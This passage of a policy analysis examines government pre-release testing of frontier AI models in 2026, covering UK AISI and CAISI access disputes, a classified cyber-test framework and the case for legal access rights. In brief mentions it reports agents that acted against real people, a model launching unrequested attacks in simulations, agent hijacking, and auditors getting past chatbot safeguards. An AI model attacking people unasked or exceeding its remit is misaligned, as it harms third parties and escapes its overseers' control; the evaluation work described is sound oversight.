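| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody has confirmed it |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph reported it; Narayan spoke of "conversations" with the US |
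| UK AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan announced it |

The evidence for the request is fairly good because officials in both governments described it, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* report. But The Indian Express reports that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

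Narayan's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. Better evidence came later, when UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. No evidence as clear has emerged for Anthropic.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained its access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption itself may have been longer, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute more than three weeks before Politico's story.

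The reversal also allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described it as letting developers give Britain early access without falling out with the administration. Britain got the reversal through diplomacy. Narayan had lobbied for it, according to the Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping ministers talk to technology executives. Asked whether the reversal would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit reported.

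He had reason to be cautious. On 12 June the US commerce secretary had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Four days later a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been given access to both models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If the order had come a few weeks earlier, it might have stopped that test too.

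The head of South Korea's AI safety institute said US restrictions on Mythos had unsettled its counterparts, and delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). They had more cause to worry than Britain did. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to get it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

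### Why the American institute went quiet

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to anonymous sources in the Hindustan Times report *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued in private. The White House gave no public reason for the halt. A spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working together on the president's AI agenda.

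Some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI already did. If they were right, the halt was partly the result of a dispute over who controls evaluations. National security alone doesn't explain stopping the reports altogether. It could justify some secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability may help attackers, but CAISI had already been able to leave such details out, as UK AISI does.

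Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, and CAISI helped to publish the incident-handling practices in October. The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to assessments of American models. If so, someone relying on CAISI's public work would learn a good deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models but little about those of the American models that most American organisations use.

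Transformer observed that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have found some that nobody wanted to publish.

The institute has also lost its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

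Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the institute reported informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, since an institute with more money might test more models while publishing less, which would help officials but no one else. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

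Britain's institute has kept publishing, but it too decides what the public sees. In 2024 it said it would publish selected results but leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information, according to techUK (2024). Parliament has had some trouble holding it to account. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute then offered a date during a recess.

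### The classified cyber tests

The order behind the June halt was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up the voluntary framework for hacking tests that the White House finalised in August. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. National security agencies build a classified set of cyber tests and a classified threshold.
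2. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks participating developers to give it each covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to anyone else.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before wider release.

The framework gives the NSA time to look for weaknesses in American systems before attackers can use the model. This purpose is sensible and fits the reason the White House official gave for making Britain wait. It is unclear whether the September request applied this framework or was a separate instruction.

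The federation's main criticism is that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because outsiders can't currently tell who qualifies. The criteria would matter to UK AISI if it wanted to apply.

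If the government doesn't say which models it has tested, the public can't tell whether a model fell below the threshold or was never tested. An outside assessor wouldn't solve this problem, and customers would get no information from the framework even if it worked perfectly.

The framework could also exclude other evaluators by using up the time before release. Thirty days of American testing followed by the EU code's 20 business days would take about 58 days. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. A developer working at that speed would probably give the second group of testers less time, or skip them. Testing in parallel would avoid this, but the September request reportedly ruled it out.

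### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access argue that a company shares more with a tester it trusts. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the evidence from 2025, OpenAI let UK AISI use helpful-only models and read the written reasoning of its safety monitor, and CAISI took control of ChatGPT Agent sessions in about half its attempts by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. A law that forces a company to hand over a model can hardly make its engineers volunteer which parts of it worry them.

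Voluntary access has also been quick. UK AISI started testing unreleased models within months of its founding, without a new law. In April 2026 it published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. When MPs asked about compulsory testing in October 2025, Narayan said the institute worked voluntarily with the leading developers and had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

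The events of 2026 support the argument about depth. OpenAI gave UK AISI a version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off, and the institute found out how readily it would attack outsiders. The year's events give less support to the claim that voluntary testing spares companies delay. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment. But the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and blocked two Anthropic models without any compulsory testing regime. Companies might prefer a legal process with a fixed deadline to decisions that depend on who has influence with the president.

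### The case for a legal right

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the news about Mythos 5.1 by saying that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent tests. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already written to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She wrote because of the attack on Hugging Face, before the dispute over access became public.

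A legal right to access models would help most when a company refuses to share them. In 2024 the MPs' committee concluded that developers who withheld models were breaking the agreement made at the Bletchley summit, and it asked the next government to name them. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The government replied that it gives no running commentary on such matters (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It gave the same answer in March to a question about xAI's Grok (Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026)).

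Yet the government named GPT-6 Astra in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October, when naming them was reassuring. A voluntary scheme relies on embarrassment to keep companies in it, so hiding refusals removes the main penalty for refusing. Publishing a list of the models the institute tested before release and the developers that declined would restore some of that pressure without a new law.

A British law probably would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wasn't offering the model in Britain, so a duty to submit models before selling them there would not have applied. Parliament could write a broader law covering every model from a company that does business in Britain. But if the US government then forbade the company to share a model, as its June order did for foreign nationals, the company would face contradictory orders. It would probably obey the US government, which can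 shut down its data centres.

The law would have been more useful against an informal request like the one Politico described. A company under a British legal duty could have told the White House that it had no choice, which would have forced the administration either to issue a formal order or to drop the matter. But the administration had used export controls in June and might well have used them again.

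Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute draws a different conclusion. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and has called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". In July, Oxford researchers had also warned Parliament that decisions abroad could quickly change Britain's access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to prepare by doing work that needs no early access, such as helping British testing firms set standards and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. The American government also has something to lose. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that keeping models from UK AISI, which has more overall capacity than CAISI, leaves some flaws in American products unfound.

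The other main argument for a legal right is that an institute that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its reports. The published record so far counts against this. UK AISI reported in August that agents running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report and with its access in doubt, it published the finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations (AI Security Institute). OpenAI still gave the institute access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 shortly after the August report. This could have been retaliation, but the limits on who could use the model and the reported White House request explain it at least as well. What the institute chose not to publish is unknown.

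A legal right to test models would not ensure that evaluators can publish their results. CAISI stopped publishing because its own government told it to, and that right would not have changed the instruction. Protecting its reports would take a separate duty to publish, with narrow exceptions for security. It would also take limits on the White House's power to dismiss CAISI's director, who in one case was dismissed after four days.

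### Duties already in law

Some governments have imposed duties on developers, but none of the duties below routinely gives UK AISI or CAISI access to a model before its release.

| Rule | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks; the developer gives its risk framework to the EU's AI Office | The developer generally chooses the evaluator |
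| California's SB-53 | Large developers publish a risk framework that also covers internal use; fines of up to $1 million for each violation | The developer writes the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits | They start in 2028 |

The EU goes furthest on testing. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The code allows exceptions to outside evaluation, for example if a company searches for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and require access to it. Other EU bodies still have to negotiate access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and at that point it had no access to Mythos 5.1.

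California can fine companies for breaking their own commitments, which gives them an incentive to keep those commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, which commits them to nothing. The scores involve judgement and the frameworks may have changed since, but the incentive to write vague commitments remains.

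Annual audits in Illinois could examine how a company makes decisions, as a financial audit does, but they would be too infrequent to replace pre-deployment tests. An auditor who visited Anthropic once in 2026, in any month, would have missed several model launches.

Executive orders are no more durable than voluntary agreements. Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, and Donald Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Only Congress could give CAISI a right of access that would survive a change of president.

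Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), can already test AI products without a company's permission and publish what it finds. In spring 2026 it covertly tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO withheld its prompts and did not name the platforms in its detailed findings, which shows that a public body can publish such results without publishing instructions.

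The auditor had this freedom but only the access any customer has. It couldn't switch filters off or test a model before release, and it agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, responded by calling for legislation and promising an early hearing on AI risks in the new Congress.
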